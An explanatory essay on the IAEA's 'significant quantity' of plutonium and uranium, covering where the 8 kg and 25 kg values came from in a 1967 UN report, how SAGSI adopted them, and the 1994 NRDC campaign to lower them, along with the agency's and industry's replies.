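# The IAEA "significant quantity" as a measure of a nuclear weapon, and whether AI could have an equivalent

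## What a significant quantity is and what inspectors use it for

A significant quantity (SQ) is the amount of nuclear material around which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, plans its inspections. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The unit exists because inspectors cannot directly check what states promised, which concerns "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". An inspector in a fuel factory or beside a storage pond can weigh powder, count fuel assemblies, measure radiation and seal containers, but will almost certainly never see a weapon. Inspectors therefore track the material a weapon would need, as a measurable proxy for the weapon itself.

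The promise comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes not to make or acquire such devices, keeps its right to civil nuclear energy, and accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and surveillance for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In June 2025 the IAEA had some type of safeguards agreement in force with 191 states. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

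Nearly all the comprehensive agreements follow one model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted in 1971. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose in the treaty's terms, as verifying that no material goes to nuclear weapons. Paragraph 28 turns this into a task for inspectors: "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes paragraph 28 as the treaty purpose in technical language. The paragraph doesn't specify how many kilograms are significant or how many days are timely, and the IAEA had to settle both afterwards.

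Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that "diversion" has no agreed legal definition, and argues that it means any use of nuclear material for a purpose the agreement prohibits. On this reading, diversion can take place without material leaving a building, and undeclared material counts as much as declared material. Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to find the weapon, or even the missing material. Carlson still thinks the Board needs enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not, and that it must look seriously at any reasonable explanation the state offers.

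### The material

A fission weapon works by splitting atomic nuclei with neutrons. Each split releases energy and more neutrons. Isotopes are forms of one element that have different numbers of neutrons. Only some isotopes are fissile, meaning that neutrons of any energy can split their nuclei. The most important fissile isotopes here are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239.

None of these materials comes ready to use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it contains at least 20% uranium-235 and as low-enriched uranium (LEU) if it contains less. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it by transmutation, the change of one element into another, when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.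 A reprocessing plant then has to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Uranium-233 comes from thorium in much the same way.

The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) classifies nuclear material by how much work is needed before it can be used in a nuclear device. Direct-use material (plutonium, HEU and uranium-233) needs no further enrichment or transmutation. This includes plutonium in spent fuel, but the IAEA categorizes irradiated direct-use material separately because extraction takes more time and effort. Everything else is indirect-use material, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate. It consists of thorium and low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium (depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium).

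Inspectors count fissile material, rather than high explosives or precision electronics, mostly because a state with a tested design and every other component still cannot produce a nuclear explosion without it. Fissile material is also the hardest part to obtain secretly, since making it takes enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing. It can also be measured. In a booklet explaining safeguards to outsiders, the IAEA (1983) contrasted nuclear material with conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria, which are much harder to detect and to account for accurately. The IAEA also noted that nuclear material was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries in the early years, so accounts elsewhere could start close to zero, with no old stocks to reconstruct.

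The fit is good but imperfect. Neptunium and americium can also sustain fission and might serve in a device, but the IAEA's Statute does not class them as nuclear material, and the agency monitors them under a separate scheme. A bigger weakness is that inspectors can measure only what they know about. Until 1991 they concentrated in practice on the material and facilities that states had declared. After Iraq's clandestine weapons programme was discovered, the Board confirmed in February 1992 that the IAEA must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct, as Hibbs and colleagues recount. There is also a legal gap, because a state that manufactured only the non-nuclear parts of a weapon might violate the NPT without violating its safeguards agreement, as Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) note in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*.

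### The definition and the values

The Glossary defines one SQ as the approximate amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture. These are the values in the 2022 edition:

| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
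| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 (low-enriched, natural or depleted) | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

For enriched uranium, a significant quantity is measured by the weight of the uranium-235 alone. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. For plutonium, the total weight counts, whatever the mix of isotopes, unless 80% or more is plutonium-238. The significant quantities for direct-use material go back to a 1967 United Nations report.

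The phrase "cannot be excluded" reflects the IAEA's assumption, when it drew up its standard inspection rules, that any state could turn diverted material into a device, whatever the evidence about that state. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a country that has declared no reprocessing plant. The IAEA still planned as if that country could extract the plutonium from its spent fuel and make a weapon with it. It did this partly for political reasons, since using the same goals everywhere meant that no state could complain of discrimination.

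Even specialists describe the unit loosely. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to a magazine article that explained an SQ as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type bomb, and to the equally common description of it as the minimum for a bomb. The first description fairly explains where the idea came from but leaves out what the number is for. The second is wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues write that a weapon is generally accepted to be feasible with less than one SQ, and Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. How far below the official values a competent designer could go is disputed.

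An SQ is also different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of fissile material that will sustain a chain reaction. Critical mass is a physical quantity that varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. According to the 1983 booklet, the minimum critical mass for an explosion is smaller than the IAEA's figures, which include manufacturing losses.

The SQ also doesn't limit how much material a state may own. A state can lawfully hold hundreds of SQs of plutonium if it declares them and keeps them in peaceful use. INFCIRC/153 does set some quantities with legal force, but they are used to exempt small holdings from safeguards. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with the uranium scaled down according to its enrichment), along with up to 10 t of natural uranium and 20 t of thorium. The plutonium limit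 is an eighth of an SQ, and the limits for natural uranium and thorium are one SQ each.

Diverting less than 8 kg is still diversion, and reading the SQ as permission to do so would be the most damaging mistake. Carlson's definition of diversion has no minimum, and Rosenthal and colleagues say the IAEA would not overlook smaller amounts, because the SQ is a figure for planning. Inspectors are generally less likely to notice a smaller loss, but some small losses are easy to notice. At a typical research reactor, inspectors count the fuel assemblies one by one, so they would notice a single missing assembly even though it holds no more than 400 g of highly enriched uranium. Losses are harder to detect at plants that process powders and liquids in bulk, because every measurement has some error. In 1983, the IAEA had to accept a goal of up to five SQs at a few large plants handling low-enriched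 uranium.

### Planning an inspection

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records what comes in, what goes out and what remains, the state reports the figures, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this to a bank account, in which the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the money there. The comparison is imperfect because money can be counted exactly and nuclear material cannot. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has touched material that should not have been moved.

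A state that diverted nuclear material would try to hide the loss. The Glossary's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are on site. Inspectors do not have the staff or access to measure everything all the time, so they use the SQ to set how large a loss their checks must be able to detect.

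The IAEA's standard rules set an inspection goal for each facility, with a quantity component and a timeliness component. The first requires enough checking to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period and that the plant has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. The second requires visits often enough to rule out an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole SQ at once. In a spent fuel pond, for example, an assembly from an ordinary light-water power reactor holds at most about half an SQ of plutonium, so one SQ corresponds to at least two assemblies. Inspectors therefore measure enough assemblies to have a good chance of finding a dummy if the operator has replaced enough of them to divert one SQ.

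Since the early 2000s the IAEA has increasingly planned safeguards for a state as a whole, but it still uses the SQ. Its analysts now work out acquisition paths, which are sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. One path in the IAEA's Glossary begins with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors may have a chance to notice something at every step, so they depend less on catching the loss at a single facility.

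A quantity is not enough to plan with, however. Eight kilograms may disappear overnight or over a year, and inspectors may be nearly sure to notice or have only an even chance. The 1983 booklet accordingly names four numbers that the IAEA had to choose:

- the significant quantity;
- the detection time, or how soon after a diversion inspectors should notice it;
- the detection probability, or the chance that they notice a real diversion;
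- the false-alarm probability, or the chance that they wrongly flag an honest state.

The size of the loss to be detected, the time allowed, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate have to be set together because each limits the others. With the same staff and instruments, inspectors who must find a smaller loss, or find it sooner, will miss it more often. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The false-alarm rate has to be limited because an inspectorate could catch every diverter by treating each discrepancy in the books as a theft, but honest states would soon stop cooperating.

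The same booklet acknowledges that none of the four can be deduced from "physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to enter into the choice. The IAEA presented the values to its Board as provisional in its safeguards report for 1977. Physics can help estimate how much plutonium goes into a weapon, but the IAEA still had to decide how many weapons were worth worrying about. It settled on one, the first weapon of a state that had none, though Rosenthal and colleagues are clear that neither the wording of INFCIRC/153 nor any technical fact required this. In a state that already has an arsenal, the booklet says, a single SQ would have hardly any political or military meaning.

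## How 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 were chosen

The IAEA took the two amounts from a United Nations report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and the cost of building them. The General Assembly requested the report in December 1966, and Secretary-General U Thant appointed twelve experts, who submitted a unanimous text in October 1967. The UN published it as *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968), which the IAEA cites by its document number, A/6858. Both amounts appear in the chapter on costs, which does not concern inspection.

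### A figure in a cost estimate

To estimate the cost of a warhead, the United Nations experts needed to know how much fissile material it contained. Their figures were "some" 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enriched to between 90% and 95%, or "some" 8 kg of plutonium that was 95% plutonium-239. They expected either amount to produce an explosion of about 20 kilotons, equal to 20,000 tons of conventional explosive, which is roughly the yield they gave for the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They gave no margin of error for either weight.

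They then multiplied the 8 kg of plutonium per warhead by the number of warheads in each programme. A small programme making one warhead a year for ten years needed 80 kg in total, while a moderate programme making ten a year needed 80 kg every year. They priced production lines that made 8, 40, 80 or 160 kg a year, all multiples of eight. On these assumptions, a warhead cost about $11 million in the small programme and $1.9 million in the moderate one.

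A rough weight was good enough for this purpose. In the experts' model of a modest nuclear force, 100 warheads accounted for about $200 million of a total of at least $1.7 billion, and most of the rest went on missiles and aircraft. An error of a kilogram or two per warhead would hardly have changed their conclusion about which countries could afford such a force. Accuracy matters far more to an inspectorate that plans its work around the same number.

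The annex credits both weights to "A Swedish study made for the purpose of this document", without giving an author or a calculation. Sweden had once had plans for nuclear weapons of its own. *Making a historical survey of a state's nuclear ambitions* explains that the country's nuclear inspectorate, SKI, later commissioned the historian Thomas Jonter to trace them. Martin Fehrm, who ran Sweden's national defence research institute, was also one of the twelve experts. The Swedish estimate may well have drawn on real weapons research, but the UN text does not give enough information to tell.

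The unanimous signatures are weaker evidence for the figures than they seem. The panel included members from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and some of them may have known better figures. But they served in a personal capacity, and any who had access to classified weights could not have published them. The experts noted that military secrecy severely limited what had been published about assembling and testing warheads.

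### From the Nagasaki bomb to 8 kg

The IAEA adopted the two weights as "threshold amounts", its older term for the approximate quantity of material needed for one device. The agency notes in its 1983 booklet that these amounts, like the SQ, include manufacturing losses. Turning metal into components leaves some of it as scrap or residue, so a state has to start with more than the finished device contains.

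The amount of plutonium in a finished device can be checked against the Nagasaki bomb. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives the bomb's reported plutonium content as 6.1 kg and its yield as 20 kilotons, the same as the UN's model warhead. Subtracting that amount from 8 kg leaves 1.9 kg for losses, just under a quarter of the starting material.

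The sum is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, because neither the UN experts nor the IAEA published a split between device and losses. The UN experts did not mention losses when they gave the figure. They wrote of the amount "required" for a warhead, which could mean the plutonium inside it or the plutonium a factory would need to make it. If the Swedish study meant the plutonium inside, the IAEA attached a loss allowance to a figure that did not include one.

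The amount of plutonium in a 1945 bomb, plus losses, roughly accounts for the 8 kg figure, but the same calculation does not work for uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimates that the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of the roughly 67 kg of highly enriched uranium that the United States had made by mid-July 1945. That is more than two and a half times the UN figure of 25 kg, which Cochran infers is based on a type of weapon that needs less uranium.

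Both amounts assume an inexperienced weapon designer. Cochran and Paine quote the IAEA's Thomas Shea, who wrote in 1992 that the SQs relate to "the potential acquisition of a first nuclear explosive" by a state without nuclear weapons. This focus on a first weapon also explains why the IAEA plans around a single device. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that the techniques of the nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce the threshold amounts, but it set those techniques aside as special cases. Cochran and Paine reject that reasoning and want much lower amounts.

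The IAEA also kept the UN experts' weights even though it defined the SQ more broadly. The experts estimated what a standard 20-kiloton warhead would need, whereas the SQ covers *any* nuclear explosive device whose manufacture "cannot be excluded". That ought to make the SQ smaller, because a device can be much weaker than 20 kilotons and "cannot be excluded" is a lower bar than "required".

### The 1977 recommendation

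The IAEA's earlier safeguards rules, from the 1960s, had no explicit technical objective, and inspectors worked out their approaches through practice. This became harder to sustain in the mid-1970s, as more countries with large nuclear industries ratified the NPT. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and other non-nuclear-weapon members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, did so in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976. Their industries then began to come under the new safeguards agreements, which referred to "significant quantities" without specifying amounts.

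The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, was asked to put numbers to that phrase. According to Cochran, SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 sent the agency's head of safeguards numerical estimates for the significant quantity, the detection time and the two probabilities. SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms, so neither plants nor inspectors were required to meet them.

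Accounts differ on who first proposed the amounts. Cochran and Paine write that SAGSI recommended them. The IAEA Bulletin, the agency's own magazine, reported in 1980 that SAGSI had "confirmed on a preliminary basis" values that the IAEA's staff were using. Both accounts could be true if the staff took the values from the 1967 UN report and SAGSI then reviewed and recommended them. Confirming existing values supports them less strongly than recalculating them would. Cochran mentions no new calculation by SAGSI, and in 1983 the IAEA still cited the UN report as its source.

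The report GOV/1911 presented these provisional goals to the Board. The IAEA meant to use them only until it had developed better ones, but they remained in use. According to the magazine article that Moore criticised, the uranium values appeared in the first *Safeguards Glossary*, published in 1980, and still underlie the agency's inspection goals. A British energy minister told Parliament that the IAEA's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the Glossary's definition (Hansard, 1990).

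### Stretching the amounts over other grades

The UN experts had estimated weights for material of weapon quality. Most of what inspectors see in civil plants is something else, and the IAEA needed a figure for that too. It kept the weights and widened the range of material they covered:

| Material | UN report, 1967 | IAEA threshold amount | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | about 8 kg, 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg, more than 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg of any plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 |
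| Enriched uranium | about 25 kg of uranium, enriched to 90–95% | 25 kg of uranium, enriched to more than 90–95% | 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more |
| Uranium-233 | no weight given in the costing | 8 kg | 8 kg |

The change is largest for plutonium. The United Nations experts explained that the longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the higher the proportion of its plutonium that is isotopes other than plutonium-239, chiefly plutonium-240. They wanted weapon-grade material to contain no more than 10% non-fissile isotopes, which means taking the fuel out early. Power reactors burning natural uranium extract about ten times as much energy from each tonne of fuel, so their plutonium is lower grade than the material in the Swedish estimate.

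The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as one significant quantity (SQ), whether it is weapon-grade or rich in plutonium-240. The exception is plutonium with 80% or more plutonium-238, which is made for generators that run on the heat of radioactive decay. Plutonium rich in plutonium-240 generally has a larger critical mass than weapon-grade plutonium, so using one figure for both is cautious about the lower grades.

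The UN's 25 kg figure for uranium was the weight of the whole metal, which at 90–95% enrichment contains between 22.5 and 23.8 kg of uranium-235. For its SQ, the IAEA instead used 25 kg of uranium-235 alone, the amount in about 26 to 28 kg of the same metal. This makes little difference for weapon-grade material, and the IAEA's 1983 booklet acknowledges that the SQs match the threshold amounts in weight "though not exactly in composition". Counting only uranium-235 matters more at lower enrichments, because a kilogram of it counts the same in uranium enriched to 20% as in uranium enriched to 95%. The UN figure cannot justify this rule, and the 75 kg value for uranium enriched to less than 20% needs a separate justification.

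The figure for uranium-233 is the least well sourced of the three. The UN experts gave no weight for it in their costing, which left out the isotope because it was rare and nobody was known to have used it in an explosive. Yet the 1983 booklet lists 8 kg of uranium-233 beside the other two threshold amounts and cites A/6858 for the whole list. The agency may have reused the plutonium figure or relied on another source that it did not name.

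### Physics, convention and negotiation

A chain reaction needs a certain mass of fissile material, which puts the amounts in the range of kilograms. Even a very good designer could not make a weapon from a few grams. Within that range, the amount needed depends on the yield, the designer's skill and how much material is lost. The assumptions made about each are policy choices, as the IAEA acknowledged in 1983.

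*Control of Proliferation*, a chapter in a 1977 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that in the year of SAGSI's recommendation, American regulators required physical protection for shipments of more than 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233. These thresholds were a fifth of the IAEA's amount for highly enriched uranium and a quarter of its amount for plutonium and uranium-233. The physics was the same, but the American rules were meant to stop thieves and saboteurs, while the IAEA checks governments that hold their material lawfully. The IAEA drew the same distinction in its booklet, adding that a national system might treat a small amount of plutonium as significant because it is so toxic.

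Much of the rest is convention. The IAEA could have made different choices about the round numbers, the single device and the equal treatment of nearly all plutonium without contradicting any measurement. The choices it made are practical because an inspector can apply one weight per material in every country without first arguing about isotopes or the skill of local physicists.

The numbers came to the Board from the agency, and no public account describes states bargaining over whether the figure should be 8 kg or 6 kg. The bargaining that can be seen is over individual plants. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, one SQ is a guideline from which the agency derives an inspection goal for each facility, taking into account how accurately the material can be measured, how much passes through the plant, and what the agency can reasonably ask of the operator. The state and the agency then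 agree on a document called a facility attachment, which includes the safeguards approach. That is how the IAEA came to accept the five-SQ goals at some large plants. The reason, according to the booklet, is that the agency's goals must be politically realistic as well as technically achievable.

SAGSI's own deliberations are the least documented part of this history. The Board meets in private, and the IAEA sends its papers to member states, not the public. Neither the booklet nor Cochran reports which other amounts SAGSI considered, or whether anyone objected to these. Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, still called the origins of the safeguards system "murky" when introducing a newly declassified cable from nearly fifty years earlier. SAGSI may have chosen 8 kg because its members thought a beginner would need that much. They may also have known that the plants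 of the 1970s could not account for much less, but the published accounts do not show how much that influenced them.

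## Whether the amounts are too high, and why they have not been changed

On 18 August 1994, two American researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General. They asked the agency to lower the significant quantity (SQ) from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium, and from 25 kg to 3 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had used the higher values, which were provisional, for seventeen years. Cochran and Paine published their reasons four days after sending the letter. Their revised report of April 1995 also reprinted the press coverage and the IAEA's reply.

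Journalists and governments were using figures like the SQ to judge how worried to be about smuggled plutonium. German authorities had just intercepted about 350 g of plutonium oxide, apparently from Russia. In the newspaper stories that Cochran and Paine collected that summer, the amount of plutonium for one bomb ranged from under 6 kg to 10 kg. The Wall Street Journal called one find "a tiny fraction" of the amount. According to the New York Times, one of the deals would eventually have involved 4 kg, which is half an SQ by the IAEA's measure and four SQs by the NRDC's.

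### The argument for 1 kg and 3 kg

Cochran and Paine called the existing values "technically indefensible", even for a state's first and simplest weapon. Much of their case depends on how powerful a device must be to count. The 8 kg figure came from an estimate for a 20-kiloton warhead, but Cochran and Paine considered one kiloton serious enough. They estimated that such an explosion in a city would cause severe blast damage over about 40 blocks, and that fire and radiation would kill many thousands more people. They calculated that even the 1945 design could have produced one kiloton with far less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb contained.

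Cochran and Paine also cited American tests from early 1951 that yielded about one kiloton with only a fraction of the IAEA's amounts. The IAEA had set such results aside as special cases that required "highly sophisticated techniques". Cochran and Paine answered that the techniques were more than forty years old and that much of the relevant knowledge had since become public. They also saw no sense in planning inspections as if every state were a beginner, since safeguards apply to countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan.

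Cochran (1998), in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards*, also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses. He put it at 24% of the starting material, thought this exceptionally high by modern machining standards, and added that a state could recover much of the scrap. Because a state could also combine small amounts taken from several plants, Cochran and Paine wanted the SQ set well below the minimum for a weapon. Their proposed 1 kg hardly meets that standard, since it is about the least they thought a very capable designer would need.

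Cochran and Paine used an imaginary fuel factory to show what a lower value would change. The factory handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg gets stuck in sealed equipment, where the operator can measure it only from outside, to within about 10%. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, just under one SQ. If the SQ were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it in the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. They argued that by waiting, the IAEA would give a state four more years to hide a diversion within the measurement error. Cochran later described a real Japanese fuel plant where about 70 kg of plutonium had built up by 1994 and the uncertainty exceeded 8 kg. The IAEA did not order an immediate shutdown.

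This evidence is stronger support for the claim that 8 kg is too high than for the claim that 1 kg is right. Cochran told the New York Times that the proposal rested on personal calculations, a close reading of government documents, and conversations with weapon experts who insisted on anonymity. Governments keep the true minimum amounts secret, so outsiders cannot check the calculations against real designs. The United States had also been exploding nuclear weapons since 1945, so its 1951 tests are weaker evidence of what a state could manage on its first attempt, which is the case the IAEA had in mind.

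### The American figures

The best official evidence came from the US Department of Energy, which makes the country's nuclear weapons. In February 1994, six months before the NRDC's letter, the department stated in a classification bulletin that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 "is sufficient for one nuclear explosive device". The rest of the bulletin is classified. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the department had "all but confirmed" the view that the SQ was too high.

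As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, the statement refers to the device alone. The SQ also includes losses, so the statement does not translate directly into an SQ of 4 kg. If a state lost 24%, as in Cochran's calculation, it would have to start with a little over 5 kg. The department also did not say what sort of designer could make such a device, and it issued no comparable statement about uranium-235. There is therefore much less official evidence against the 25 kg figure than against the 8 kg figure.

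To protect material at home, the United States uses still lower amounts, much like those of 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil plants, applies its strictest rules to what it calls a formula quantity. According to the NRC's *Formula quantity*, a plant holds one when

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000.

Uranium-235 counts towards the total only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. A plant reaches the limit with 5 kg of uranium-235 alone, with 2 kg of plutonium alone, or with a mixture such as 2.5 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium.

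The rules still aim to prevent theft and sabotage, according to *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations. A formula quantity is an amount that a plant *has*, and a plant with that much must have stronger guards, barriers and accounting, whereas an SQ is an amount that has gone *missing*. A plant can put a fence around 2 kg of plutonium relatively cheaply, but it is much harder to notice that 2 kg has gone from a factory handling tonnes of it, particularly if the factory's owner is hiding the loss.

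A closer comparison is an American accounting rule in the eCFR, which requires plants to be able to find out quickly whether they have lost a "significant quantity". The rule defines this as more than one formula kilogram, which is 1,000 g calculated with the same formula. That is 1 kg of uranium-235 or 400 g of plutonium, a twentieth of the IAEA's plutonium value. But a national regulator, unlike the IAEA, can order a search, close the plant and call the police. It can also usually assume that the government is on its side, while the IAEA has to consider that the government may have taken the material.

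| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Loss that inspectors plan to detect |
| US Department of Energy statement, 1994 | 4 kg | none given | Amount that can suffice for a device |
| NRC formula quantity | 2 kg | 5 kg | Holding that triggers the strictest protection |
| Proposal by Cochran and Paine | 1 kg | 3 kg | Loss that inspectors should plan to detect |
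| US accounting rule | more than 0.4 kg | more than 1 kg | Loss that a plant must be able to confirm quickly |

The Department of Energy graded its own stocks more finely. According to Cochran and Paine, the strictest protection began at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 for metal and material that could be converted directly. For high-grade material in other chemical forms, such as oxides and solutions, it began at 6 kg of plutonium or 20 kg of uranium-235. These amounts are not far below the IAEA's, and oxides and solutions are common in the plants that IAEA inspectors visit. Cochran and Paine did not pursue this comparison, but it makes the IAEA's values look less unusual than a comparison with the formula quantity does.

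### The replies

The Wall Street Journal reported on 23 August 1994 that the IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd explained. "They set the benchmarks." The newspaper's paraphrase goes further than its quotations, in which Kyd accepted only that "weapons-sophisticated countries" could make a bomb with less. The IAEA had already said this in 1983. The dispute was about whether a beginner could do so too.

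Kyd also said that the agency had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries and spent $68 million a year on inspections. Kyd estimated that this spending could easily double if inspectors had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. The agency's 121 member states preferred the higher values partly for that reason.

Bruno Pellaud, the Deputy Director General in charge of safeguards, replied formally on Blix's behalf on 13 September. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. But he wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and, after weighing "all factors", had each time found too little justification for a change. The factors were the mass of material, its isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. Pellaud did not name or date any of the reviews, and he did not dispute any of the NRDC's figures.

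The cost of an inspection affects how much checking the agency can promise, but not whether a device would explode. The inclusion of cost shows that the agency was in practice treating the SQ as a setting on the inspection system. Pellaud listed it among the "implementation parameters" of safeguards, and it would be misleading to read it as a finding about weapons.

Pellaud also argued that detection has no sharp cutoff. Inspectors have some chance of noticing any loss, so a diverter cannot assume that 7.9 kg is safe. This is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on how fast the chance falls as the loss gets smaller. Suppose that a plant's accounts can just reveal a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the accounts would reveal a loss of 4 kg about half the time and a loss of 1 kg about one time in nine. Seals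 and cameras improve those odds, though nobody can say by how much. A state that needed only 4 kg would therefore face a real risk of discovery, but a far smaller one than the official goal suggests.

Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the NRDC's sharpest critic among weapon scientists. He agreed that sophisticated designers could use less material but thought it unclear that terrorist groups could, and said that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His warning is fair to anyone who equates the theft of a kilogram or two with the theft of a bomb, but it has less force against changing the IAEA's values, because the agency's inspections are aimed at governments, some of which have large nuclear laboratories. Ted Taylor, another former Los Alamos designer, disagreed with Mark and praised the NRDC for performing a public service.

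The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing adviser to the US government on nuclear arms, took a position between these two. He told the New York Times that the plutonium value should clearly come down to at least 4 kg, "and perhaps somewhat less", if it was to represent a hazardous amount. That condition assumes that the number should describe danger rather than what inspectors can afford to look for. William Quirk, a weapon expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, was less concerned with the exact figure, but thought it probably made sense to lower the value if that was economically feasible.

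The nuclear industry doubted that the amounts should be lowered. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels, said companies would have to refit factories, trucks, planes and trains to measure smaller quantities, at a cost so high that nobody would do it. Meigs also said that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and that the priority should be to get "renegade" states to accept the existing rules. The lack of known diversions does not show that none happened, since a successful one would not appear in the record. Meigs's claim was also slightly overstated, because Iraq had separated a small amount of plutonium in violation of its safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

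Meigs suspected a "hidden agenda" to shut down reprocessing. Cochran was fairly open about it, telling the same newspaper that the world would be better off without weapon-usable materials in commerce. As long as they were in commerce, Cochran added, safeguards had to rest on "hard facts, not myths". This motive is a reason to look carefully at the NRDC's choice of the lowest plausible figure, but it does not affect the Department of Energy's 4 kg, which came from a government that did not want the SQ lowered.

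### Why the values stayed

Kyd and Pellaud gave different accounts of who was responsible for the numbers. Kyd said that member states set them, while Pellaud described reviews in which the agency reached its own conclusions. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a third account, in which the IAEA has no weapon expertise of its own and relies on the nuclear-weapon states for advice on such questions. In 1990 Blix asked those states whether the definitions needed revising, and received no reply. (The Office of Technology Assessment also traces the original values to information from the weapon states in the mid-1960s, which does not fit the United Nations report's credit to a Swedish study.)

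The governments with the relevant knowledge had reasons not to share it. One was ordinary secrecy. Another, according to weapon experts whom the New York Times consulted in 1994, was that they wanted bomb-building to look difficult to states and terrorists who might try it. The same experts suspected that governments had kept the controls loose to help a strong nuclear industry grow. Both suspicions are plausible, but the newspaper cited no documents to support them.

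More practically, the United States held back because a lower SQ would create extra work. A policy of zero real growth had kept the safeguards budget essentially flat in real terms since 1985, even as new countries and plants came under inspection. Members approved a modest increase in 1992, but the agency never received it because the Soviet Union paid nothing that year. The United States thought the policy allowed extra money for new tasks that the agency could not refuse, but it could not persuade other members. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that lowering the SQ without new money would have weakened existing safeguards, because inspectors would have had to do a harder task with the same effort.

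The sums were small by the standards of governments. If the $68 million had doubled, the United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, would have owed roughly $17 million more a year. Getting members to agree to an increase was harder, and the shortage of money that officials described was partly a result of this disagreement. Many members valued the IAEA mainly for its technical assistance and would resist any increase for safeguards without a matching increase for assistance. Members also argued about who should pay.

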